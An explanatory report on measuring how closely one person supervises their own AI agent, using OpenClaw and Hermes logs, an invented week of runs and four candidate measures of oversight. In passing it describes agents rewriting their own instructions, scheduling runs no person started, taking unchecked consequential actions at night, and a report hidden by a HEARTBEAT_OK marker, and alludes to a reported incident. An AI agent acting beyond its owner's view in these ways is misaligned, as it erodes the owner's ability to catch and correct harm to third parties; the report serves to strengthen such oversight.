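# How to measure how closely a person supervises their own AI agent

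## Personal AI agents and what it means for one to act unchecked

A personal agent is an AI agent that one person sets up and runs, and that keeps running between conversations. It works through the owner's email, files, command line and web accounts, and does some of this work while the owner is asleep or busy. Every owner supervises their agent to some degree, but different ways of measuring that degree can give very different results for the same person in the same week. It therefore matters which measure tracks the risk that the agent does something harmful and nobody stops it.

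### How a personal agent works

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use agents built on its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling an outside service. OpenClaw is a well-known open-source program that private individuals can use to run one. According to freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub starred the project within its first week, in late January 2026. Many people first heard of it from the developer AJ Stuyvenberg, who let his agent handle emails with car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price.

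A run is one stretch of agent work, from the event that starts it until the agent stops. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* describes the stages of a run. The program first combines the incoming message, the session history and the agent's standing instructions into a text, which it sends to a language model. The model returns either a reply in words or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do one specific thing, such as run a command, send a message or change a file. The program checks that the call has the right form, carries it out, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final reply, or until a time limit or the owner ends the run. Each tool call counts as one action. No stage needs a person, and the default time limit is 48 hours for each attempt with a given model.

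The standing instructions are ordinary text files in a folder on the owner's machine. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for the persona and its boundaries, USER.md for a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md for what the agent should remember long term. The program copies the files' contents into the model's input at the start of each new session. A July 2026 version of the list also includes HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist for the agent's periodic wake-ups.

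Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university research group's guide to the program, notes that these files are all plain text that the agent can read, edit and extend. They include the checklist for wake-ups, which the agent will rewrite if the owner asks. OpenClaw also suggests a line that owners can add to the wake-up prompt if they want the agent to update the checklist on its own initiative. The agent can therefore write part of the instructions for its later runs.

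A trigger is whatever starts a run, and there are three kinds. The first is a message from a person. The second is a schedule, which may be a heartbeat (a timer that wakes the agent at a fixed interval to check whether anything needs doing) or a cron job (a task set to run at stated times). The third is an outside event, such as an incoming email or a request from another program; OpenClaw's *Automations* covers both examples. That page, OpenClaw's newest on the subject, calls cron jobs "automations" and keeps the old command name as an alias, but "cron job" is the clearer term. OpenClaw's scheduler can also start a job when a watched command finishes. Such a run belongs with the outside events, even if the job is listed among the scheduled ones.

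### One owner and no second reviewer

When a company uses an AI agent, usually one person configures it, another uses the results, and someone in security or audit can ask for the records. A private owner has to fill all of these roles alone or leave them empty. If the owner misses a bad action, the person it harmed is likely to be the next to notice.

EU law also treats the two cases differently. The EU AI Act, the Union's general regulation of AI systems, places its duties for users of AI on the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in the course of "a personal non-professional activity". *Article 2* of the act also exempts natural persons from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope,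 definitions, AI literacy* confirms that the July 2026 amendment kept both wordings. Someone whose agent sorts family email and books restaurant tables therefore has no duty under the act to watch it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the act's requirements for deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties can apply to a firm but not to a private owner acting for private purposes. They cover only high-risk systems, so a firm whose agent answers routine mail would be exempt too.

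The exception is less clear in borderline cases. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of who counts as what under the act, lists the exception among the boundaries that need careful examination. A freelancer's agent may answer a client and then a cousin from the same mailbox and under the same instructions, so that a single log records both professional and personal use.

The exception also does not protect other people affected by a personal agent. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page, an explanatory passage of the act, notes that the use of an AI system may affect people other than the deployer. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, argue that these people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy, because they bear consequences without having delegated anything. A company may have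 a complaints desk, but someone who receives a strange email from a personal agent can only reply, and the agent itself may answer.

### Supervision and autonomy

Supervision consists of the person reading, refusing, interrupting and undoing the agent's actions, while autonomy is what the agent has the permission and ability to do. Two owners can use the same configuration, including tools and approval prompts (requests that the owner allow or refuse one action before it happens), and still supervise very differently. For example, one might read each command before answering, while the other answers from a phone's lock screen.

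Autonomy is the easier of the two to measure, because much of it depends on the software. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues proposed scoring it by inspecting the code that runs an agent and grading it on impact and oversight. They tried the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Such a score can show that the software allows for a human decision, but not that anyone is there to make it.

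Zhu and Cai guard against the same confusion by distinguishing the model, the harness (the software around the model that handles its tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which the actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority. In these terms, OpenClaw is the harness, and supervision is something the delegating person does. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button, which is part of the harness, as proof of effective control.

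Writing "always ask me before sending mail" in AGENTS.md is not supervision, though the owner may see it that way, because the owner does nothing further. The instruction does not reliably limit the agent's autonomy either. According to OpenClaw, the part of AGENTS.md about tools only gives guidance on how the owner wants them used and does not control which tools exist. To remove the agent's ability to send mail, the owner has to change the tool policy.

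More autonomy does not always call for more supervision. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API and had Claude rate each for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Automated health checks of computer systems during heartbeats averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An owner with limited attention would do better to supervise the chemical work. The ratings are a model's estimates, which Anthropic could check only in part, and some of the calls may have been simulations, but a contrast this wide probably holds despite these limitations.

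The study also found that people who had used Anthropic's coding agent for longer switched off step-by-step approval more often and interrupted the agent more often. From this it concluded that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. That is close to the idea needed here but incomplete, because an owner who is in a position to intervene, with the prompt open on the screen, can still press yes without reading it.

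### The unchecked action

A consequential action is one that is hard to undo or that affects other people, money or accounts. It is unchecked if the owner would not have stopped it or undone it in time had it been harmful. The quantity to estimate is the share of consequential actions that are unchecked.

The definition is conditional because harmful actions are rare. For most owners, nothing goes wrong in most weeks, so a careless owner with good luck has the same record as a careful one. The definition therefore covers actions that were in fact harmless. For each action in the log, the test is whether the owner would have caught a harmful one in its place, such as one with a wrong recipient or a changed account number, if the hour, the trigger and any prompt had been the same.

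An owner can check an agent's action after the fact only if they would notice a mistake while it can still be undone. Suppose the agent sends an email at 3:10 a.m. in a heartbeat run, without a prompt, and the owner reads the report at breakfast. The email went unchecked, however carefully the owner reads, because it can't be recalled. If the agent had instead moved a folder that was backed up, reading the report at breakfast would count as a check, provided the owner would notice if it had moved the wrong one.

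A payment is harder to judge when the agent asks for approval first. For example, an agent asks before it pays an invoice, and the owner, standing in a queue, says yes within two seconds. This is nominal approval, which means that the log records an approval whether or not the owner examined the action. If the owner would also have approved a payment to a false account number, the payment was unchecked.

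An owner can also check an agent's actions by interrupting it, but only actions it has not yet begun. In OpenClaw, a message the owner sends during a run goes into that run by default. OpenClaw then skips queued actions but lets a tool that is already running continue. An owner who interrupts while the agent is sending the third email in a series can therefore stop the fourth, but perhaps not the third.

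The share of consequential actions that go unchecked describes how closely an owner supervises the agent, but it should not be used as a measure of danger. If the owner halves the share while the agent takes twice as many consequential actions, the number of unchecked actions stays the same. Owners should therefore report the number of consequential actions alongside the share.

Nobody can read the share of unchecked actions straight off a log, because it concerns what would have happened. Owners who want a figure will reach for something they can count, and there are four obvious candidates:

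- Time between human messages is how long the agent goes from one message by its owner to the next.
- The share of runs started by a schedule is the number of heartbeat and cron runs divided by the number of all runs.
- The share of actions approved beforehand is the number of actions for which the owner answered yes to an approval prompt, divided by the number of all actions.
- The share of outputs read afterward is the number of runs whose reports the owner opened, divided by the number of all runs.

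### What the owner has to log

All four measures can be calculated from one log with a line for each action. An action is a single tool call, as in Anthropic's study. Anthropic had to analyze calls from its public API individually because it couldn't reliably group them into sessions. A person running their own agent has access to the whole session and can label each line with its run number.

| Field | What to write down | What it is for |
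|---|---|---|
| Time | When the action happened; on separate lines, when the owner sent each message | Time between human messages; timely reading |
| Trigger | Message, heartbeat, cron job or outside event; for a cron job, also its identifier and who created it | Share of runs started by a schedule |
| Action | The tool, its arguments and the grade of consequence | Restricting any measure to consequential actions |
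| Prompt | Whether an approval prompt appeared | Share of actions approved beforehand |
| Answer and delay | Yes or no, and the seconds between prompt and answer | Telling examined approvals from nominal ones |
| Opening | Whether the owner opened the run's report, and when | Share of outputs read afterward |
| Undo | Whether the owner could undo the effect, and until when | Timely reading |

*Fields of the log, one line for each action.*

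OpenClaw already records part of this log. Its audit ledger keeps the source and result code of each tool call but not the arguments, so it can show that the agent used a messaging tool at 14:02 but not who the message went to. The arguments are in the session transcript, so the log needs data from both. A plugin can write each entry as the call happens, since OpenClaw lets plugins intercept tool calls before and after they run. It is sensible to keep the log where the agent has no write permission.

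An owner who counts an OpenClaw agent's runs by scrolling back through the web chat will miss most of the heartbeats, because the chat hides heartbeat prompts and the replies in which the agent reports that nothing needs attention. According to OpenClaw, the underlying transcript can still contain these messages.

The field for whether the owner opened a report is the hardest to fill. OpenClaw can issue a receipt confirming that a final reply reached the intended conversation, but a delivered report may sit unread for a week. The owner can receive reports as links that record when someone opens them, or tick reports off by hand. Even then, the field doesn't show whether the owner understood the report.

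A measure of supervision needs to record whether each of the agent's actions can be undone and for how long. A deleted file can be restored until the bin is emptied, and a payment can be cancelled until the bank executes it. The person has checked an action in time only if they read about it while it can still be undone.

#### Grading consequence

An action is consequential if the owner could not undo it alone within ten minutes, or if it affects another person, money or an account. The ten-minute limit is arbitrary, and another would work as well if the owner applies it consistently.

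Searching the web, reading the inbox and drafting a letter that stays in the drafts folder are inconsequential under this rule. Sending the letter is consequential, and so is accepting a calendar invitation, because someone else will expect the owner to turn up. The owner should grade each action by what it does, not by how it turned out, and should grade doubtful cases as consequential. The owner should do this before looking at the prompt and opening fields, because they may otherwise be tempted to downgrade actions that went unchecked.

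An edit to the agent's own instructions in AGENTS.md, or a new cron job, should count as consequential if the runs that follow from it could reach people, money or accounts. The owner can reverse an edit to AGENTS.md in seconds, but every new session starts from the edited text until they do.

A yes-or-no grade is cruder than Anthropic's ten-point risk scale, but two owners can apply it without sharing a model and a set of grading instructions, and they will mostly agree. It also catches more actions than a test for irreversibility alone. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where an agent repeatedly edits and tests files. A personal agent that handles mail and bookings should have a larger share of consequential actions, though no one seems to have published a figure.

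#### Runs that the agent scheduled for itself

An agent can create cron jobs, and the runs of those jobs should not count as person-started, even if a person's request led to them. Suppose the owner writes on Monday, "Keep an eye on flights to Lisbon," and the agent creates a job that runs every six hours. By the following Monday, the job has run 28 times. All 28 runs trace back to the owner's message, but the owner was present only for that first conversation.

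The log should record the trigger that directly started each run, so all 28 runs are listed as started by a schedule. A note in the same field should give the job's origin: its identifier, the run in which the agent created it, and whether the owner had asked for it. Creating the job is a separate action, with its own line in Monday's run and its own grade. If the agent created the job during a heartbeat and nobody had asked for it, the note will show a chain of runs that no person started. This is useful to know, though it doesn't change the count.

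The records needed for this exist. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, as of July 2026, describes a run history for each job and a task record for each run, so an owner can match a run to its job and the job to the tool call that created it. A reminder that comes due can wake the heartbeat, and the owner should count the resulting run only once, under the cron job. Some jobs only execute a fixed script without querying a model, so they are not agent runs and should be left out of the total.

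### An invented week

The rest of this report uses one example, with invented, round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. The agent has a heartbeat every half hour, or 336 a week, and cron jobs that run twice a day. The owner starts 50 runs by message and has set up no outside events as triggers.

| Trigger | Runs | Actions | Consequential actions | Approval prompts | Prompts for consequential actions |
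|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 336 | 480 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cron job | 14 | 280 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Person's message | 50 | 1,240 | 60 | 300 | 50 |
| Total | 400 | 2,000 | 100 | 300 | 50 |

*The invented week, by trigger.*

Most heartbeats involve little work, averaging fewer than one and a half actions each, while a cron run has 20 actions and a person-started run about 25. All 300 prompts appear in runs the owner started, and the owner approves every one. The other 1,700 actions go ahead without a prompt, either because a standing rule (a setting that allows a whole class of actions in advance) covers them or because the program does not require approval for that kind of action.

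During the week the owner opens the reports of 100 of the 400 runs. The consequential actions then divide as follows.

| What happened | Consequential actions |
|---|---|
| A prompt appeared and the owner answered yes | 50 |
| No prompt; the owner opened the report in time to undo the action | 10 |
| No prompt; the owner opened the report too late | 10 |
| No prompt; the owner never opened the report | 30 |
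| Total | 100 |

*The 100 consequential actions of the invented week.*

For forty of the 100 actions, the owner was not prompted and did not read about the action in time, so those forty were unchecked unless the owner happened to be watching and could have interrupted. Whether another ten were checked depends on whether the owner would have recognised a harmful action in the report. The 50 prompted actions are the hardest to classify, because the owner approved every one and we can't tell from the log whether they would have refused a harmful one.

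## Time between human messages

Time between human messages is the simplest of the four measures to compute. The owner lists the times of their messages to the agent, subtracts each time from the next, and summarises the gaps in one figure. An owner who wrote a minute ago is more likely to be around to stop a bad action than one who last wrote yesterday.

### What counts as a message

The owner first has to remove everything they did not write from the list. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers' conversations with coding assistants, excluded 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, partly because those logs mix users' messages with tool outputs and system callbacks. OpenClaw transcripts have the same problem because they can contain heartbeat prompts. If the owner counted these as messages, they would never find a gap longer than half an hour, even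 if they had been on holiday for two weeks. Messages from other people should also be removed, since they are outside events.

Approval clicks are better left out, because the share of actions approved beforehand already covers them. The same applies when the agent asks for permission in the chat and the owner types "ok". An "ok" in reply to a finished report is harder to classify. It suggests that the owner was at their phone, but they may not have read the report. A workable rule is to count only messages that contain an instruction, a question, a correction or a refusal.

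A message's length is a poor guide to its content, since "run the tests" is a real instruction in three words. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes instructions for simulating users of coding agents, with most messages under 20 words and many only one to eight words long, such as "yes". These lengths are weak evidence about real users. Tang and colleagues found no classifiable intent in 1,233 of 76,231 real messages (1.6%), but a "yes" can have an obvious intent and still show no sign that the person reviewed the agent's work.

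### Mean, median or time-weighted mean

Suppose the owner sends 20 messages on the Wednesday of the invented week, one every 15 minutes from 9:00 to 13:45, and next writes at 9:00 on Thursday. That makes 19 gaps of 15 minutes and one of 19.25 hours. The median gap is 15 minutes and the mean is 1.2 hours. Judging by either figure, the owner seems to be rarely away for long.

The agent can act at any time, however, and a moment picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. On this Wednesday it has an 80% chance of falling in the gap of 19.25 hours. To find the average length of the gap around a random moment, the owner weights each gap by its own length:

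time-weighted mean gap = sum of the squared gaps ÷ total time

Here that is (19 × 0.25² + 19.25²) ÷ 24, or about 15.5 hours. On average the random moment falls halfway through its gap, so the mean wait for the next message is half as long, about 7.7 hours. Heartbeats come at even intervals, so the mean wait after a heartbeat run is roughly the same.

The table shows how these figures change if the owner also counts 60 approval clicks, spread evenly over the morning's work, or a single "ok" sent late in the evening.

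| What the owner counts | Median gap | Mean gap | Longest gap | Time-weighted mean gap | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 messages | 15 minutes | 1.2 hours | 19.25 hours | 15.5 hours | 7.7 hours |
| The 20 messages and 60 approval clicks | 3.6 minutes | 18 minutes | 19.25 hours | 15.5 hours | 7.7 hours |
| The 20 messages and an "ok" at 11:22 p.m. | 15 minutes | 1.1 hours | 9.6 hours | 7.8 hours | 3.9 hours |

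*One day of the invented week under three ways of counting.*

Counting the clicks as messages cuts the mean gap by three quarters, although the owner is away for just as long. The time-weighted mean hardly changes, which is a good reason to prefer it, but one bare acknowledgment in the middle of a long absence halves it. Splitting the log at midnight has much the same effect because it divides the night into two gaps of 10.25 and 9 hours. The owner should therefore leave out bare acknowledgments, calculate over the whole week, and report the longest gap alongside the time-weighted mean.

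Another approach is to measure how much of the time the person is present. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long staff worked with coding agents by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counts once, even if the person was active in several sessions. On the invented Wednesday, 20 of the day's 144 windows, or 14%, contain a message. A burst of short messages barely raises this figure, but one long absence can give the same figure as many short ones.

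### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured turn duration among real users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A turn is shorter than the gap between the user's messages. For example, if a user sends two messages 15 minutes apart and the agent works for only the first 45 seconds, the turn lasts 45 seconds.

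The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggested this may have been because many new users arrived quickly and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

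The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks better models cannot be the whole explanation, and suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks. It acknowledges that turn duration is an imperfect measure of these changes. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and so does an agent that splits the work among subagents.

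*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 coding sessions collected from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so the overall pattern is similar. The mean turn lasted 3.5 minutes when the developer wanted to understand or test code and 6.3 minutes when the developer wanted code written. These means may include other agents, but they are so far above the median that the median clearly reveals little about the time spent in long turns.

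Both datasets are mostly about software, and the developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters of one logging tool. For the owner of a personal agent, a more serious limitation is that Anthropic's turn data cover only interactive use, so they can't show how long a heartbeat run at 3 a.m. goes on unattended.

### Interruptions and live watching

An owner may supervise between messages by watching the agent work. Such an owner writes only when something looks wrong, so interruptions are one of the few signs of watching that appear in a log.

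Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

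This is plausible, and it suggests that some people who stop approving actions still watch. A user can only interrupt a turn while it is running, and half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so many of those who interrupted were probably at the screen. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many turns people watched, because someone who watches a turn and sees nothing wrong leaves no more trace than someone who is away.

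The rise could have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers toward approving each action. Many people who disliked the tool will also have quit well before 750 sessions, so the users who get that far are a selected group. The study charts automatic approval and interruption separately against experience, so it doesn't show that people interrupt more in the sessions where they use automatic approval.

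The reasons for interrupting matter too. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much; and in 7%, the user had received enough help to go on alone. Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but the categories don't separate those from corrections of ordinary misunderstandings.

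Baumann and colleagues found a lower interruption rate, about 4.5% of turns, and it stayed fairly level from January to September 2026. Because that trend is over calendar time, it doesn't show whether individual users interrupt more as they gain experience. Developers pushed back much more often once the agent had finished. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something didn't work. A language model assigned these labels, and in a test on 100 prompts it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether there was pushback. Even if the true rate is rather lower, many developers were clearly looking at results. Looking at code after the agent finishes is often early enough, because developers can discard a bad edit before anyone uses it, but it is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

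For agents outside Claude Code, Anthropic estimated human involvement from tool calls on its public API. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, but only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It treats both figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Involvement is also a looser standard than supervision, since a person who sets a task and then leaves counts as involved.

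### How long the agent can be left

Whether 15 minutes or 19 hours is a long time to leave an agent alone depends on the agent. Researchers in human-robot interaction use the term "neglect tolerance" for how long a machine can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain neglect time with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its progress on any one run ends abruptly, but its effectiveness averaged over many runs declines gradually with the time since the user last paid attention. Neglect time is how long this average takes to fall to the minimum the user will accept. It is shorter when there are more obstacles.

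Researchers can measure how long a robot stays effective without help by giving it random goals and timing it. They can also watch real users and record the time from one instruction until either the robot's effectiveness drops too low or the user steps in. The second method accounts for problems that users notice before the robot does, but it also depends on trust, because a nervous user steps in sooner and the robot then appears less able to work alone.

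Olsen and Goodrich use neglect tolerance to calculate the share of a person's time that a robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by interaction time plus neglect time. If an agent can be left for four hours and each check takes ten minutes, supervising it takes 10 ÷ 250, or 4%, of the owner's time. Robot designers generally want this share to be low. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect tolerance to work out how far a person could use the free time for other tasks or other robots. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) notes that recent robot research has often tried to minimise interaction with the user. A long gap is therefore a failing only when it exceeds the time for which the agent can safely be left.

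To apply the concept to a personal agent, performance must be measured by more than progress on the task. The robot in the example fails by stopping, which is harmless, but an agent can finish its task quickly, send the result to the wrong person, and still score highly on progress. Olsen and Goodrich warn of a similar problem with a robot that approaches its target at full speed while driving into a dead end.

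A stricter standard bases the time limit between human messages on how long the agent usually runs before it takes a consequential action, since that is when a check could first matter. In the invented week, heartbeat and cron runs together take 40 consequential actions in 168 hours, or one every 4.2 hours. If the owner sets the limit at four hours, the agent exceeds it for 15.25 hours on Wednesday, or 64% of the day.

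A week without harmful actions is only weak evidence that an owner can safely loosen the limit. If harmful actions occurred at random, on average once every 56 hours, about one week in twenty would still pass without any.

### Counting the actions in each gap

Even a well-chosen time limit can mislead, because agents do very different amounts of work in the same time. The four-hour limit comes from heartbeat and cron runs. A run that the owner starts by message averages 25 actions, 1.2 of them consequential, and may finish in a few minutes.

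Coding agents often take several actions after a single human message. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. The typical number was about five in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 in expert sessions. *SWE-chat* recorded 2 million tool calls and 229,000 prompts, or roughly nine calls per prompt. *Codified Context* (2026), which logged a single software project over 70 days, counted 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns, or about six turns per prompt. Turns and tool calls are different units, so this last figure isn't directly comparable.

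Differences in model speed make this measure even less reliable. If a new model does the same work in half the time, and the owner therefore replies sooner, the gaps shrink and supervision seems to have improved, although just as many actions follow each message. Speed distorts neglect tolerance in a similar way. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the user can neglect it for longer even though it is no more capable.

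In other cases the gap is long because the agent has little to do. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses Claude Code records from companies, put the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, including idle time. A small sample of the longest turns included one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that was only repeating a check every ten minutes and producing no output. Leaving either agent alone for an afternoon would have posed little risk to its owner.

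Gaps of the same length can contain very different amounts of agent activity. On the invented Wednesday, the 19.25-hour gap contains about 38 heartbeat runs. If both of the day's cron runs also fall within it, the agent takes about 95 actions during the gap, five of them consequential. If the owner moves both cron jobs to the morning, the agent takes about 55 actions during the gap, only one of them consequential. The time-weighted mean is 15.5 hours in both cases. The owner should therefore record the number of consequential actions in each gap alongside its length.

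This count does not correct for messages that have no content. An owner can keep every gap short and the number of actions in it low by sending "ok" or "go on" every few minutes without looking at anything. The owner of MJ Rathbun, an agent behind one of the reported incidents discussed later, kept in touch with it through short replies.

The measure can also make a careful owner look absent. Someone who reads every report within minutes and finds nothing to correct may not write for days, just like someone who has forgotten that the agent is running.

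## Share of runs started by a schedule

Another way to judge how much an agent works alone is to check what started each of its runs. Scheduled runs, whether heartbeat or cron, begin when nobody has just asked the agent for anything. A high share of them may not mean that the owner is absent, though, because most scheduled runs are heartbeats, and their number depends mainly on a default setting.

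### What happens on a heartbeat

OpenClaw publishes its heartbeat documentation without a version number. As of early July 2026, a heartbeat under the default settings went as follows.

1. The timer fires every 30 minutes, or every hour if the program reaches Anthropic's models through an account login or access token. An interval that the owner has set overrides both.
2. OpenClaw decides whether to skip this heartbeat. It sets no limit on hours unless the owner adds one, so 3 a.m. is as good as noon. It does skip if the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md is empty, or if the checklist consists of timed tasks and none is due. If the agent is busy, it tries again later. If there is no checklist file at all, the heartbeat goes ahead and the model decides what to do.
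3. OpenClaw sends the model a standard prompt in the form of a user message. The agent is to follow the checklist strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The model also receives the history of the main conversation.
4. The agent works through the same loop of model replies and tool calls as in any other run. It has ten minutes, unless the owner has set a different limit.
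5. If HEARTBEAT_OK stands at the start or end of the final reply, OpenClaw removes it, and drops the rest of the reply if that is no longer than 300 characters.
6. OpenClaw treats any other reply as an alert. It sends alerts to an outside channel such as WhatsApp only if the owner has chosen one, because the default delivery target is "none".

The 300-character allowance can hide a real report. Suppose the agent ends a run with "Paid the plumber's invoice and moved Thursday's appointment to Friday. HEARTBEAT_OK". OpenClaw doesn't deliver this report because the agent mistakenly included HEARTBEAT_OK.

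The delivery setting covers only the agent's reply to its owner, so an agent with a mail tool can still write to other people during a heartbeat. Under the default settings, an agent can therefore act at any hour and does not message its owner about it. The owner can still find alerts in the web chat, which hides only routine heartbeat messages.

In late April 2026, OpenClaw had the same defaults for interval, hours and delivery. By July it had added the ten-minute limit, a tool the agent can use to say whether to notify the owner, and a rule that heartbeats wait while a cron job is running. Changes like these alter the number of runs, because a skipped heartbeat never reaches the model and isn't a run. The owner should therefore count the heartbeats that reached the model rather than multiply 48 by the number of days. If an agent's checklist has only one task, due every two hours, the timer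 fires 336 times a week but starts at most 84 runs.

The timer doesn't start every heartbeat run. Another program can send OpenClaw an event that starts one immediately, and the log should list that run under outside events. By default, the event waits for the next scheduled heartbeat, in which case the timer is the trigger. If an immediate event doesn't specify a session and several agents have heartbeats, OpenClaw starts a run for each of them.

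### Heartbeats in another program

Hermes Agent, a program similar to OpenClaw, uses the word "heartbeat" more narrowly. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes it as one recurring instruction that the owner attaches to a conversation, such as checking every ten minutes whether a software update has gone through. It runs only when the conversation is idle, and if it misses several turns, it makes up for them with a single run. The agent can stay silent if nothing has changed, but approval prompts and failures remain visible.

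Hermes also has cron jobs. Each runs in a fresh session without the conversation's history, and there can be any number of them. Nous Research recommends heartbeats for monitoring something during a conversation and cron jobs for recurring work such as reports.

A Hermes heartbeat is therefore likely to run while its owner is nearby. A ten-minute heartbeat set for an eight-hour working day produces up to 48 scheduled runs, as many as OpenClaw's default timer produces in 24 hours, and the owner may see every result as it arrives. Any difference between the two programs in the share of scheduled runs would mostly reflect their designs.

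Both programs give the heartbeat prompt to the model as a user message, so an owner who sorts runs by the sender's role in the transcript will mistake these runs for ones a person started. The owner has to use the program's own records to identify what triggered a run. Even those records need careful reading, because Hermes's count of heartbeats includes runs that started and then failed. Nous Research warns that the count doesn't prove that the model responded or that a message went out.

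### Runs, actions or consequential actions

In the invented week, schedules start 350 of the 400 runs, or 87.5%. The share is very different if the owner counts actions instead of runs.

| Trigger | Share of runs | Share of actions | Share of consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 84% | 24% | 10% |
| Cron job | 3.5% | 14% | 30% |
| Both schedules together | 87.5% | 38% | 40% |
| Person's message | 12.5% | 62% | 60% |

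*The invented week, counted in three units.*

Heartbeats make up most of the runs but account for only a tenth of the consequential actions, about one for every 34 heartbeat runs. A cron run averages two. This fits Anthropic's finding that heartbeat checks score high on autonomy and low on risk. An owner who used only run counts to find where unattended harm could come from would study the heartbeats and overlook the two daily cron jobs.

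The share of runs started by a schedule also changes whenever the owner adjusts the timer. The next table assumes that the agent takes the same consequential actions in scheduled runs at every timer setting, because the same emails and appointments need attention.

| Heartbeat setting | Scheduled runs | All runs | Scheduled share of runs | Scheduled share of consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
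| Every 30 minutes | 350 | 400 | 87.5% | 40% |
| Every 30 minutes, 9:00 to 22:00 only | 196 | 246 | 80% | 40% |
| Every hour | 182 | 232 | 78% | 40% |
| Off, with its work moved to the cron jobs | 14 | 64 | 22% | 40% |

*The invented week under four heartbeat settings.*

If an owner switches to an account login for Anthropic's models, the share could fall from 87.5% to 78% even though they supervise the agent as closely as before.

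Counting all actions removes this problem but creates another, since a tool call that reads a web page counts as much as one that pays a bill. If the owner asks for research that takes 500 searches, the scheduled share of actions falls from 38% to 30%, even though the agent does as much on its own as before.

The measure to report is therefore the share of consequential actions that happen in scheduled runs, along with the raw counts and separate figures for heartbeats and cron jobs. For example, 40 of 100 consequential actions might happen in scheduled runs, 30 in cron jobs and 10 in heartbeats. This measure counts only actions that can do lasting harm, and it doesn't change just because the timer runs more or less often. Its drawbacks are that the owner has to grade the actions and that the counts may be small. If an agent takes only ten consequential actions a week, one action shifts the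 share by ten percentage points, so it is better to pool a month of data.

Counting runs still helps the owner notice new schedules if they look at the count for each cron job rather than the overall share. The job that checks flights to Lisbon every six hours would add 28 runs a week. That would raise the scheduled share only from 87.5% to 88.3%, but triple the number of cron runs from 14 to 42.

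### Runs started by outside events

Suppose the invented owner now also lets every incoming email start a run, and 100 emails a week add 100 runs with 20 consequential actions. The scheduled share of runs drops from 87.5% to 70%, and the scheduled share of consequential actions from 40% to 33%. By this measure the owner supervises more closely, but the only change is that the agent does more without being asked.

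The remedy is to report the share of consequential actions that occur in runs the owner did not start. This share rises, as it should, from 40% (40 of 100) to 50% (60 of 120).

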